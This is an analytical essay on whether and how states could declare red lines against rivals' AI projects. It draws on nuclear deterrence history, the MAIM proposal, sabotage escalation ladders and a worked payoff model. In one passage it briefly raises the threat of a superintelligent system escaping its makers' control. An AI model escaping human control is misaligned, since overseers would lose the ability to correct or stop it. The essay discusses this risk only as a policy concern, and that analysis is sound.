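# How states could declare AI deterrence thresholds to their rivals

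## What a declared AI deterrence threshold is

An AI deterrence threshold is the AI activity or capability in a rival state that would lead another state to act against it. The activity might be a very large training run, or a project in which AI systems take over the work of designing their successors. The response might be a cyberattack on a data centre or, in the extreme case, a missile strike. Such a threshold is also called a "red line". It is declared when the state tells its rival what the threshold is before the rival reaches it.

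Governments have declared thresholds for other states' nuclear and chemical weapons for decades. The idea of doing so for AI is recent and has so far come from researchers. Searches up to 4 December 2026 found no government that had declared an AI threshold. Whether a government should declare one, and in what words, depends on a few terms from deterrence theory that people often use loosely.

### Deterrence, compellence, declaratory policy and assurance

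Deterrence means persuading a rival not to do something by threatening to punish it or make the action fail. Compellence means using threats or force to make a rival stop or undo something it is already doing. The distinction goes back to Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped much of Cold War nuclear strategy. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) describes deterrence as upholding the status quo and compellence as trying to change it. She adds that deterrence has failed once a state has used force, whereas compellence can include limited force.

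Declaratory policy is what a state says about when and how it would respond, as distinct from what it plans to do or would actually do. An assurance is a promise not to carry out the threatened response if the rival stays below the threshold.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 includes an example of each. In September President Kennedy tried deterrence, warning that the gravest issues would arise if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba, but it failed. In October he turned to compellence, ordering a naval blockade and demanding that the Soviets remove the missiles. In the same televised speech he stated a declaratory policy that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States, and would retaliate in full. Nobody can know whether he would have done so. Five days later he gave an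 assurance that the United States would not invade Cuba once the missiles had gone.

With AI, deterrence and compellence are easy to confuse because the projects in question are already running. Suppose Beijing warned Washington against letting AI systems take over AI research entirely, at a time when no American company had done so. That would be deterrence, and the United States could comply by carrying on as before. A demand that an American company abandon a training run halfway through would be compellence, and a president who gave way would do so publicly. A declaration that begins as deterrence can also become compellence without being reworded, because a laboratory may be crossing the threshold a year after the announcement, even if none had reached it at the time.

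### The parts of a complete declaration

On Schelling's account, as Lonergan sets it out, a state making a deterrent threat has to communicate it clearly and direct it at something the rival values. The rival has to find the threat credible and believe that complying will spare it, since a state that expects punishment either way has no reason to hold back. For a government drafting a declaration, these requirements translate into six parts.

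The meaning of a declared threshold depends first on who declares it. A rival will interpret the same words differently when they come from a head of government, who can commit armed forces, than when they come from an adviser, who cannot.

The text also has to specify which kind of AI work it covers, for example by the size of a training run or by how much of the research AI systems do without human direction. Lonergan doubts that states can do this well at present. It is hard for a state to convey a threat about a future superintelligent system (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) when it cannot picture the system or name reliable signs that a rival is close to building it.

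Two governments could agree that fully automated AI research is the threshold and still disagree about whether a particular company had crossed it. A complete declaration would therefore specify what the state will treat as proof, such as intercepted communications, satellite images of a new site, inspection findings, or a rival's refusal to allow an inspection.

The response is the part people usually mean when they speak of a threat. It can be specific or vague, and it can come in stages.

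The assurance is a statement of what the rival may safely do. For AI, it has to cover a great deal, because the chips that train a frontier model also run chatbots and business software. Without an assurance, the rival could take the threat as aimed at its whole AI industry.

Finally, a declared threshold has an addressee, most obviously the rival government. But Lonergan points out that the real object of deterrence may be the private firms that build the systems, whose interests can differ from their government's. Allies and voters at home will also be listening.

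Kennedy's statement about missiles launched from Cuba had four of the six parts: a speaker (the president), an activity (a launch), a response (full retaliation) and an addressee (the Soviet Union). It contained no assurance. It also set no standard of evidence, but it hardly needed one because a missile launch is a discrete event that radar can detect. An AI project offers nothing so distinct, so the standard of evidence is probably the hardest part of an AI declaration to write. The list helps identify what a given text leaves open, but a statement can lack some of these parts and still deter, and strategists disagree about how much vagueness helps.

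### Why anyone proposes thresholds for AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) set off most of the current debate by proposing Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. The name comes from the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI.

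The argument starts from the fear that one country will gain a decisive lead in AI. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, with 10,000 copies working around the clock. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year. The first country to get there might then find weapons that upset the nuclear balance, for instance by locating submarines or mobile missile launchers that currently survive by hiding. Hendrycks and colleagues call this outcome a strategic monopoly. It would threaten a rival's survival, and so would a project that went wrong, since a superintelligent system that escaped its makers' control would endanger every country.

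They then argue that such a project is vulnerable to attack and sabotage. Frontier training needs large data centres, and nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A foreign intelligence service could still recruit or extort a buried site's employees, or hack its software. Training runs are also unpredictable enough that sabotage could pass for an ordinary fault.

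Hendrycks and colleagues arrange a rival's possible responses as a ladder. The lowest rung is espionage against developers' communications and devices. Above it is covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run or making chips fail more often. Next are open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that feed them, and then physical attacks on the same targets. At the top is broader hostility, including threats against things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, given how much a state could do with the lower rungs.

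Much of this ladder lies beyond deterrence as Schelling defines it. A state that corrupts a rival's training run has already used force, and its threat has failed to deter that project, though the sabotage may deter the next one. One practical reason to declare a threshold is that a victim who mistakes covert sabotage for a software bug learns nothing about where the threshold was.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers, with no treaty required, but they say the regime needs upkeep. They want states to clarify the escalation ladder to each other and make their readiness to escalate common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes an attack on a training run for the start of a war. They also recommend putting data centres far from cities and using inspections to distinguish destabilising projects from everyday AI services. These inspections could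 perhaps be carried out by AI systems that report only whether a site complied.

They leave the trigger for sabotage undefined. In their account, a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes that its project poses an unacceptable risk, so the threshold depends on the rival's judgment. They list defining escalation thresholds and signalling intent among the field's "wicked" problems, meaning open-ended ones with no final technical fix. A declared threshold would be an attempt to define the trigger.

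In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy splits the deterrence argument into three claims and estimates the odds of each. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the state that might strike, though he notes that the roles could be reversed. He estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built artificial superintelligence (ASI). If so, he gives about a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American development by at least six months. If both hold, he gives about a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives roughly a 25% chance that all three hold. The figures are one researcher's judgement, and changing any of them would change the result considerably.

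The other claims depend on the first, and there are serious grounds for doubting it. Delaney notes that even a superintelligent system might fail to disable all of a rival's nuclear weapons. If a few dozen warheads survived, the state leading in AI would still have to treat its rival with care, and the rival would have less reason to strike early. Analysts also disagree about whether AI would weaken nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues count AI-generated deception, a "fog of war machine", among the things that might erode it. Lonergan cites the scholar Edward Geist for nearly the opposite conclusion, that if AI helps states hide and mislead, disarming first strikes become harder and nuclear deterrence holds.

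A government has an interest in thresholds if it thinks a rival might believe the first claim and act on it, even if it has not settled the question itself.

### Development, attack and domestic safety

An AI deterrence threshold in the MAIM sense limits what a rival may develop, so the rival can cross it before the system has harmed anyone. A government could instead set the threshold at an attack carried out with AI, such as an AI-run operation that shuts down a power grid. Lonergan thinks states have a better chance of deterring particular uses of AI than of deterring its development. She draws an analogy to cyber policy, where great powers have struggled to deter malicious hacking in general but have had more success with specific attacks in specific contexts. A threshold for attacks also needs less new policy, because a state that already threatens to retaliate for the loss of its power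 grid can make the same threat whether a person or an AI system ran the operation. However, the opacity of AI may make it hard to prove that the attack was deliberate.

Deterring development is harder. Lonergan argues that if every government believes superintelligence would bring an enormous advantage, no threat may be strong enough to outweigh it. Deterrence here also depends on a state either having the capability or not, but there may be no clear point at which it gains it. It depends, too, on the assumption that a country which builds a powerful system will promptly put it to effective military use, which armed forces often fail to do with new technology. But she allows that a state able to credibly threaten the power supplies, data centres and chips needed for further progress may be able to influence a rival's choices without defining superintelligence.

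A domestic safety rule has a different purpose again, which is to govern a country's own developers. The clearest recent example is the *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an invitation to press ahead and self-police.

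Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord at length. Each company monitors its models for dangers in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. The company corrects any problems. The accord makes no threat against a foreign state, and its intended audience is the companies' customers and the public. It also does not name automated AI research, the development that worries Hendrycks and colleagues most, as an area of concern, although the words "areas like" could cover it.

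Confusing these categories could lead a state to misjudge what its rival is prepared to fight over. A Chinese official might mistake an American safety standard for a deterrent threat, or an American official might mistake a warning about AI-enabled cyberattacks for a warning about training runs.

### What governments have published

The natural places to look for an American threshold are the country's two main strategy documents. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) sets overall priorities. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, suggests that the strategy may frame relations with China almost exclusively in economic terms, and warns that a crisis over Taiwan could quickly bring great-power competition back to the centre of policy. A strategy framed in economic terms is unlikely to contain a threat against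 Chinese AI projects, though it could.

The defence strategy comes closer to a declared threshold, since its subject is deterrence. According to CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?*, the Pentagon released it on 23 January 2026 and continued to stress deterring China in the Indo-Pacific. The central sentence in the Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026) reads: "We will deter China in the Indo-Pacific through strength, not confrontation." The speaker and the target are clear, and "not confrontation" hints at an assurance, but the sentence doesn't specify what China would have to do to earn it. It also doesn't specify an AI activity, a standard of evidence or a response.

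The public version is also only a summary. KCSI's *The 2026 U.S. National Defense Strategy* explains that American law requires a classified strategy for the congressional defence committees, with an unclassified summary. The classified text could contain a threshold, but it would only be a plan until somebody told China about it, at which point it would count as declaratory policy.

The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order Trump signed on the same day as the accord, has the most relevant-sounding title but is about terminology. It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they would have written "Artificial Intelligence", according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. For now the new term keeps the old legal definition. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands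 AI As “Super Intelligence*, a legal commentary, gives that definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set, which is broad enough to include a film recommendation service. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a new definition.

The order makes no threat, but it makes one harder to word clearly. Hendrycks and colleagues use "superintelligence" to mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If an American official now warned China against developing "super intelligence", the warning would, under the order's legal definition, cover every AI system in China.

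The table sets the American statements against the six parts.

| Part | Defence strategy's sentence on China | "Super Intelligence" order | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Department of War | President | President and six company leaders |
| Rival AI activity | None | None | None; it covers the companies' own models |
| Evidence | None | None | Internal checks and an outside auditor |
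| Response | "Strength", with no detail | None | Companies fix their own faults |
| Assurance | A hint, with no conditions | None | None to a foreign state |
| Addressee | China and domestic readers | US federal agencies | Customers and the public |

Of the three, only the accord has any mechanism for evidence, and that mechanism applies to American companies. American diplomacy has not filled the gap. Mondaq reports that Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation. Days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

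The position is less certain for other governments. General searches found no declared threshold in a Chinese position paper or in a British or Russian strategy, but without a line-by-line comparison of those countries' documents, they could have missed a passing sentence. A private warning from one government to another would leave no public trace.

American policy may soon become clearer. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) describes a new task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play in AI, and its remit reportedly includes how Washington should respond to AI incidents. Even a firm recommendation on incidents could leave open what the United States would do about a Chinese project that had not yet caused one.

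## Explicit thresholds and strategic ambiguity

A government warning a rival about the rival's AI projects can state an exact threshold and an exact response, or it can leave one or both open, which strategists call strategic ambiguity. Nuclear powers have faced this choice for decades, and their policies range from unconditional pledges to deliberate refusals to explain.

### What a state can leave vague

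Ambiguity about the threshold leaves a rival unsure which act would bring a response. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, cites American generals who have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, but nobody has said how destructive the attack would have to be.

A state can specify which act will bring a response without saying what the response will be. In March 1996, Defense Secretary William Perry said that if any country used chemical weapons against the United States, the response would be "absolutely overwhelming" and "devastating", but he declined to say whether it would be nuclear. Sagan (2000), in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, traces this policy of "calculated ambiguity" to James Baker, Secretary of State during the 1991 Gulf War.

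A state can also leave uncertain whether it would act. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, gives Taiwan as an example. The implicit red line is the start of a large-scale Chinese attack, but American policy leaves open whether US forces would fight.

Deterrence can fail in different ways depending on what a state leaves vague. A rival that doesn't know the threshold may cross it by accident. If it knows the threshold but not the response, it may decide that it can withstand whatever follows. If it doubts that the state is willing to respond, it may risk crossing the threshold.

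### The case for precision

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argues that a state making a threat has to convince its rival that it is committed, with no comfortable way out if the rival goes ahead. He therefore thought that a state should, as a rule, threaten that it *will* act. A state that says it *may* act also admits that it may not, so its rival can conclude that it is not committed.

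Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) argues that enemies tend to settle on limits that are simple and conspicuous. "No gas" is such a limit because both sides can see at once whether somebody has broken it. "Some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom, and each side will answer them to suit itself.

Thresholds based on differences of degree are also vulnerable to what Schelling called salami tactics, in which a rival advances in small steps. He compared this to a child whose parent has told it not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with its feet in the water, then stands up, then wades a little, and no step is enough worse than the last for the parent to feel able to punish it.

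A precise threshold is useful to the rival too. A government that knows the limit can tell its laboratories to stay below it and check that they have. If it knows only that some projects would be unacceptable, it cannot give them that instruction, and a laboratory might cross the threshold before anyone in the government notices. With a precise threshold, allies and neutral states can also judge more easily whether a response was justified.

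### The case for vagueness

A precise threshold lets a rival work out how much it can do without consequences. The French strategist Bruno Tertrais raised this objection to an American no-first-use pledge, a promise never to use nuclear weapons before an enemy does. *Some Thoughts on No First Use* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2009) quotes him as arguing that an enemy who believed the pledge could use chemical weapons on the battlefield, or release biological weapons on civilians, without fearing a nuclear response.

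Vagueness does not entirely remove this problem, because a rival can still probe the threshold. Sagan writes that a nuclear threat can fail if an enemy designs a chemical or biological attack to cause relatively few casualties, believing it will fall below the unstated threshold.

A vague threat also does a state less damage if it decides not to carry it out, because the state can present a mild reaction as what it had in mind all along. A leader who has named both the act and the response, and then does nothing, suffers more political damage (an audience cost). Vague wording can also cover AI developments that its drafters did not foresee, while a threshold written around current training methods could miss new ones.

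Schelling's work supports part of this case. His "threat that leaves something to chance" suits a state that cannot credibly promise to start a nuclear war but can credibly take steps that make one more likely. He pictured the brink of war as a steepening slope where a climber may slip without choosing to. But the uncertainty in his argument comes from events that neither side fully controls. A president who words a threat vaguely to keep his options open retains full control, which on Schelling's account weakens the commitment.

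Sagan rejects the common claim that deterrence needs uncertainty. In his account, deterrence works when the harm a rival expects from punishment, multiplied by its estimate of the probability of being punished, exceeds its expected gain. Vagueness helps only if it raises the rival's estimate of the harm or the probability.

### Nuclear Posture Reviews and China's pledge

In April 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher gave a fairly precise assurance that the United States would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty unless they attacked the United States, its forces or its allies in association with a nuclear-armed state. Soon afterwards, as Sagan recounts, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies grew concerned about chemical and biological weapons in Iraq, Iran, North Korea and Libya. In 1996 the United States signed, without reservations,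 protocols promising not to use nuclear weapons against members of an African nuclear-weapon-free zone. It then announced that the promise would not limit its options if a member attacked it with weapons of mass destruction.

American policy continued to change in the Nuclear Posture Reviews, in which successive administrations have set out the role of nuclear weapons. Leaked passages of the 2002 review listed retaliation for chemical or biological attacks as a possible use. The 2010 review, which was more precise, ruled out nuclear use against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that were meeting their non-proliferation obligations, and warned that any of them that used chemical or biological weapons would face a devastating conventional response. Sagan had recommended roughly this policy a decade earlier. But the review reserved the right to change the assurance if the biological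 threat grew.

The 2018 review relied more on ambiguity, stating that the "extreme circumstances" in which the United States would consider nuclear use could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, take this to cover a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If so, a threat meant to protect power grids could also deter attacks on American data centres, since China could not be sure that hacking a data centre would stay below the nuclear threshold. The 2022 review kept the phrase "extreme circumstances" and rejected a no-first-use pledge, on the grounds that rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons capable of strategic-level damage.

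No country carried out a mass-casualty chemical or biological attack on the United States under either the precise 2010 text or the vague versions, so the record cannot show which deterred better. Precise wording also may not last. A government that relied on the 2010 text would have had to revise its assumptions in 2018.

China's policy has been steadier. On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons at any time or under any circumstances. The pledge is mainly an assurance, but it implies a threshold, since only a nuclear attack on China would release it from the promise. The pledge does not specify the scale of China's response.

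Foreign analysts still doubt China's no-first-use pledge. They ask whether China would keep it while conventional missiles were destroying its nuclear forces, or whether a demonstration explosion at sea would count as first use. Sagan, quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, answers a similar worry by arguing that declaratory policy signals intent and shapes expectations even if some uncertainty remains. For decades, China also stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which made the pledge easier to believe.

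Mazarr suggests a comparable pledge for AI in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. A country that made this pledge would also give up the threat on which an AI deterrence threshold depends.

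### The January 1991 letter to Iraq

The best-known test of calculated ambiguity is President George H. W. Bush's letter to Saddam Hussein on the eve of the Gulf War, dated 5 January 1991. It is sometimes attributed to Secretary of State James Baker, who carried it to Geneva. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Eases Up on Timing for a Full Pullout*, the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, refused to accept the letter because he thought its tone disrespectful. The White House then published the text, which is in the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on President Bush's Letter* (1991).

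The letter specifies what Iraq must not do. It rules out chemical and biological attacks and the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields, and says Saddam Hussein will be "directly responsible" for terrorist acts against any coalition member. It is vague about the consequences, saying only that the American people would demand the "strongest possible response" and that Iraq would pay a "terrible price".

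Iraq then did two of the three things. Iraqi special forces set fires throughout Kuwait's oil fields, and Saddam Hussein ordered terrorist attacks on American targets. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Issues Ultimatum to Iraq* (1991) reported that Iraq denied burning the wells, but Sagan treats Iraq's responsibility as established. Iraq did not use chemical or biological weapons during the war.

Baker and others credited the nuclear hint for this restraint, and some Iraqi testimony supports them. The head of Iraqi military intelligence later said that Saddam Hussein's advisers had told him the Americans would answer gas with nuclear weapons. Sagan is sceptical because Iraq could win sympathy abroad by presenting itself as the victim of nuclear threats, and because telling his commanders that he had saved the country from a nuclear attack was less embarrassing for Saddam Hussein than admitting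 he had feared for his own position. The same letter did not prevent the fires or the terrorism.

In Geneva, Baker had given a more specific warning than the letter did. He told Aziz that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, the United States would aim to remove the Iraqi regime as well as liberate Kuwait. That warning applied only to the one act that Iraq did not commit. This fits the idea that a precise threat deters better than a vague one, but a single case cannot establish it. Saddam Hussein may also have seen little military value in using gas against troops with protective equipment.

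The nuclear part of the threat was largely a bluff. At Camp David on 24 December 1990, Bush had ruled out nuclear retaliation even for a chemical or biological attack. Baker later wrote that he had deliberately left Aziz with the opposite impression. Sagan thinks a rival who has read these memoirs may take the next president's vague nuclear hint for another bluff. That president would then be tempted to make a more explicit threat, which would be harder to withdraw.

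### The commitment trap

Sagan's main objection to calculated ambiguity is that a vague threat can still bind the leader who makes it. He lists five things that affect whether a rival believes a threat:

- the interests at stake
- the likely cost of the rival's counter-attack
- the leader's general reputation
- the legitimacy of the response abroad
- the damage to the leader's reputation from failing to follow through

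A rival can estimate the first four before any leader speaks, and it will discount speeches meant to change its estimate because every leader has a reason to exaggerate. A threat adds credibility mainly by making it more damaging for a leader to back down, so it also makes him more likely to carry out the threat if deterrence fails, even when he would otherwise have chosen a milder response. Sagan calls this the commitment trap.

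His main example is Kennedy, whose September 1962 warnings about missiles in Cuba were vague about how the United States would respond. Once he knew the missiles were there, he still treated the warnings as commitments. "Last month I should have said that we don't care," he told his advisers. Because he had said the opposite, he believed that doing nothing would increase the danger.

Ambiguity also requires many officials to keep to the same vague wording. In 1996 an assistant to Perry, apparently on his own authority, named the nuclear bomb that the United States would choose to destroy a suspected chemical weapons plant in Libya. The outcry forced the Pentagon to abandon ambiguity and announce that it wasn't considering nuclear weapons against the plant. In 1998 the head of US Strategic Command told reporters that nuclear weapons "will be used" in response to rogue states' weapons of mass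 destruction, which went beyond official policy. Sagan argues that a president may feel bound by such remarks, even unauthorised ones, if he thinks that allies and enemies took them seriously.

Tertrais replies that there can be no trap without a promise of a nuclear response. He also finds it hard to believe that a president would order the gravest military act since 1945 for the sake of reputation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation finds this inconsistent with his argument that a no-first-use pledge would make allies doubt American protection, which suggests he thinks reputation matters in nuclear affairs. Sagan accepts that no president would use nuclear weapons after a very small chemical attack, and argues only that earlier statements could tip the decision toward nuclear use after a serious one.

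The evidence is inconclusive. Kennedy's warnings led him to a naval blockade, far short of using nuclear weapons. In 1991 Bush hinted at nuclear use while privately ruling it out, as Tertrais would expect. But Iraq never used gas, so nobody knows whether Bush would have kept to that decision if a gas attack had killed thousands of Americans. Scholars also disagree about whether leaders are wise to worry so much about their reputations, although Sagan says scholars agree that leaders do worry about them.

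A vague threat may lead a rival to act in ways that make a disaster more likely. Saddam Hussein appears to have authorised officers in a special unit to use chemical and biological weapons if a nuclear attack destroyed Baghdad. Sagan argues that American vagueness about the timing of a nuclear strike encourages arrangements like this, because a leader who fears a first strike wants someone left who can retaliate. Such arrangements increase the number of officers who could start a war by mistake.

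A president who warned of "grave consequences" if China fully automated its AI research could fall into the same trap. If intelligence agencies later reported that it had, the president might approve a cyberattack he would otherwise have rejected, because allies would remember the warning. The vague wording would let him choose how to respond, but having given the warning, he would find it harder to do nothing.

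### A worked example

The author's own model, with invented numbers, shows when a vague threshold restrains a rival more than a precise one and when it does so less. A rival chooses how far to push its AI programme on a scale from 0 to 100 and gains one point for each step. If it crosses the other state's threshold, that state's response imposes a loss, L, but does not halt the programme. A rival that has decided to cross a known threshold may therefore as well go to 100.

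Suppose the rival gains one point per step and loses L = 100 points if it crosses the threshold. If it knows the threshold is at 60, it can stop there and keep 60 points, or go to 100 and end up with nothing, so it stops at 60. Now suppose it believes the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 100. Each step beyond 50 gains it one point but adds a 2% chance of losing 100, an expected loss of two points. It therefore stops at 50, ten steps earlier than when it knew the threshold.

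With a weaker response, where L is 45, a known threshold still deters the rival, which would end up with 55 points by crossing it and 60 by stopping. But if the threshold is vague, each step past 50 gains the rival one point and loses it only 0.9, so it keeps going to 100 and ends up with 55 points instead of the 50 it would have had by stopping.

More generally, the known threshold holds whenever L is above 40, while the vague one holds only when L is above 50. Under the vague threat, the rival must give up more, so enforcing it takes a heavier punishment. An openly declared threshold at 50 would produce the same results as the vague one, so a state that really would act at 50 gains nothing from vagueness in this model. Vagueness helps a state that would not act until 60 but wants its rival to fear that it might act sooner.

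The rival can also misjudge the range. Suppose the real threshold is 60 and L is 100, but the rival believes the threshold lies between 70 and 100. It stops at 70, believing this is safe, but has already crossed the threshold. It ends up with minus 30, and the other state has to carry out a threat, which it could have avoided by stating the threshold clearly.

A rival that is too fearful can be just as dangerous. Suppose the threshold, L, is 60 and the rival believes it could be anywhere from 30 to 100. Stopping at 30 would give the rival 30 points and going to 100 would give it 40, so it goes to 100. If it had known the threshold was 60, it would have stopped there and kept 60 points.

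| What the rival believes about the threshold | Loss (L) | Where it stops | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is at 60 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Anywhere from 50 to 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| It is at 60 | 45 | 60 | 60 |
| Anywhere from 50 to 100 | 45 | 100 | 55 |
| Anywhere from 70 to 100, but it is really at 60 | 100 | 70 | Expects 70, gets −30 |
| Anywhere from 30 to 100, but it is really at 60 | 60 | 100 | 40 |

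The model assumes that the rival knows how much it would lose, that the response is certain once it crosses the threshold, and that both sides can see how far the programme has gone. Critics of AI thresholds attack the last assumption most often.

### Whether AI offers a line to draw

David Abecassis's MIRI essay lists seven conditions for deterrence, the first three of which concern the red line. The rival must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. Abecassis thinks MAIM fails all of them.

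Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development has no equivalent of an unmistakable nuclear strike. If the United States moves gradually towards superintelligence, China has no obvious point at which to object, and the United States can proceed by salami tactics. Abecassis makes the same argument about automated research, since AI's help to researchers will grow smoothly. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that the early stages of AI improving AI are arguably already visible in how much AI engineering relies on coding agents.

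Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does specify a useful line, which a rival state crosses when a huge number of its AI systems design the next generation with full autonomy. They call this an intelligence recursion and distinguish it from research in which AI merely assists people. They also argue that a threshold doesn't have to be precise. No country has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although nobody has said exactly where the threshold for cyberattacks lies. Laws constrain people even when they use imprecise words like "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some thresholds are too vague to be useful, and give "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) as an example. Governments could start with a rough line and sharpen it through continuing talks about particular developments.

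These comparisons are weaker than they look. A rival may have left the power grid intact for reasons other than the threat, just as Iraq may have had other reasons for not using its gas. Bringing down a grid is also a single act, and a state knows whether it has ordered it. "Reasonable" works in law partly because a court decides what it means, but no court could settle whether a Chinese laboratory had become too autonomous. The proposal for talks is more persuasive, because diplomats could agree on which arrangements are acceptable without first defining superintelligence.

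*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found participants divided on whether red lines are a good idea. One called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to capture. A benchmark score is easy to state, but a laboratory could exceed it without automating its research, or automate its research without exceeding it.

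### Whether a rival could see it crossed

A clear threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a rival has crossed it. The Modern War Institute at West Point compares the problem with detecting the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. American and British weather aircraft caught radioactive particles from the explosion on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe the result. There is unlikely to be a comparable way to detect superintelligence.

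In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two ways American agencies could misjudge China's progress. They might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence when it was preparing a national cloud computing service, or they might miss a new model design that put China far ahead. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to monitor, but Arnold argues that new algorithms and more efficient use of data could matter as much. His example is R1, a model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, which surprised senior American policymakers. DeepSeek had spent considerably less on it than American companies had on comparable systems. Spying meant to prevent conflict can also provoke it, because an agent who can measure a laboratory's progress may also be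 able to steal its work.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of war, but argue that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They see MAIM as part of the remedy, because states need a strong reason to accept inspections of their data centres, and the threat of sabotage provides one.

Abecassis considers it circular to threaten sabotage in order to obtain inspections, because without inspections a state cannot tell when to carry out the threat. He suggests that the state would have to threaten other targets, such as ordinary AI services or assets unrelated to AI, which would be more provocative. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that a state can begin with espionage and a rough threshold. But its first threats would then rest on the poorest evidence, when both sides had the least practice at interpreting each other.

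Mazarr is more critical. He accepts that the transition is dangerous, but thinks a standing threat of attack would make it more so. In an earlier RAND essay with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, he argued that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", with a high risk of misperception. He would instead combine the no-attack pledge with better intelligence and AI infrastructure that is harder to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient. Rivals would not need to define when to strike if neither could cripple the other's AI programme in one attack.

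### Whether the line comes too late

Hendrycks and Khoja defend one threshold most firmly, the full automation of AI research. Abecassis objects that this is the last possible moment to act. The step from permitted work, such as AI that writes software, to a decisive military advantage might be very short, and an intelligence recursion could reach superintelligence before a rival detected it. Arnold worries that if two governments both fear this, each will be tempted to attack first on incomplete evidence.

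Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would give a rival time to disrupt it. If those projections are wrong, they say, the inspections MAIM recommends could support earlier thresholds with a wider margin of safety. This partly concedes the objection, since the threshold they named would then have to be replaced before it was ever tested.

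Abecassis would set the threshold much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Foreign governments can observe these more easily than how a laboratory organises its research. But an early threshold would also stop many harmless uses of AI, and he accepts that it would delay some of the technology's benefits. Arnold's DeepSeek example suggests that better algorithms could also reduce the computing power a dangerous project needs. A state could then reach superintelligence without crossing the threshold, and the first of Abecassis's seven conditions would fail.

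A government can set a threshold close to the danger, though outsiders can barely tell when it has been crossed, or choose one they can observe that also catches much harmless work and may miss the danger. Vague wording lets the government postpone this choice but doesn't remove the difficulty.

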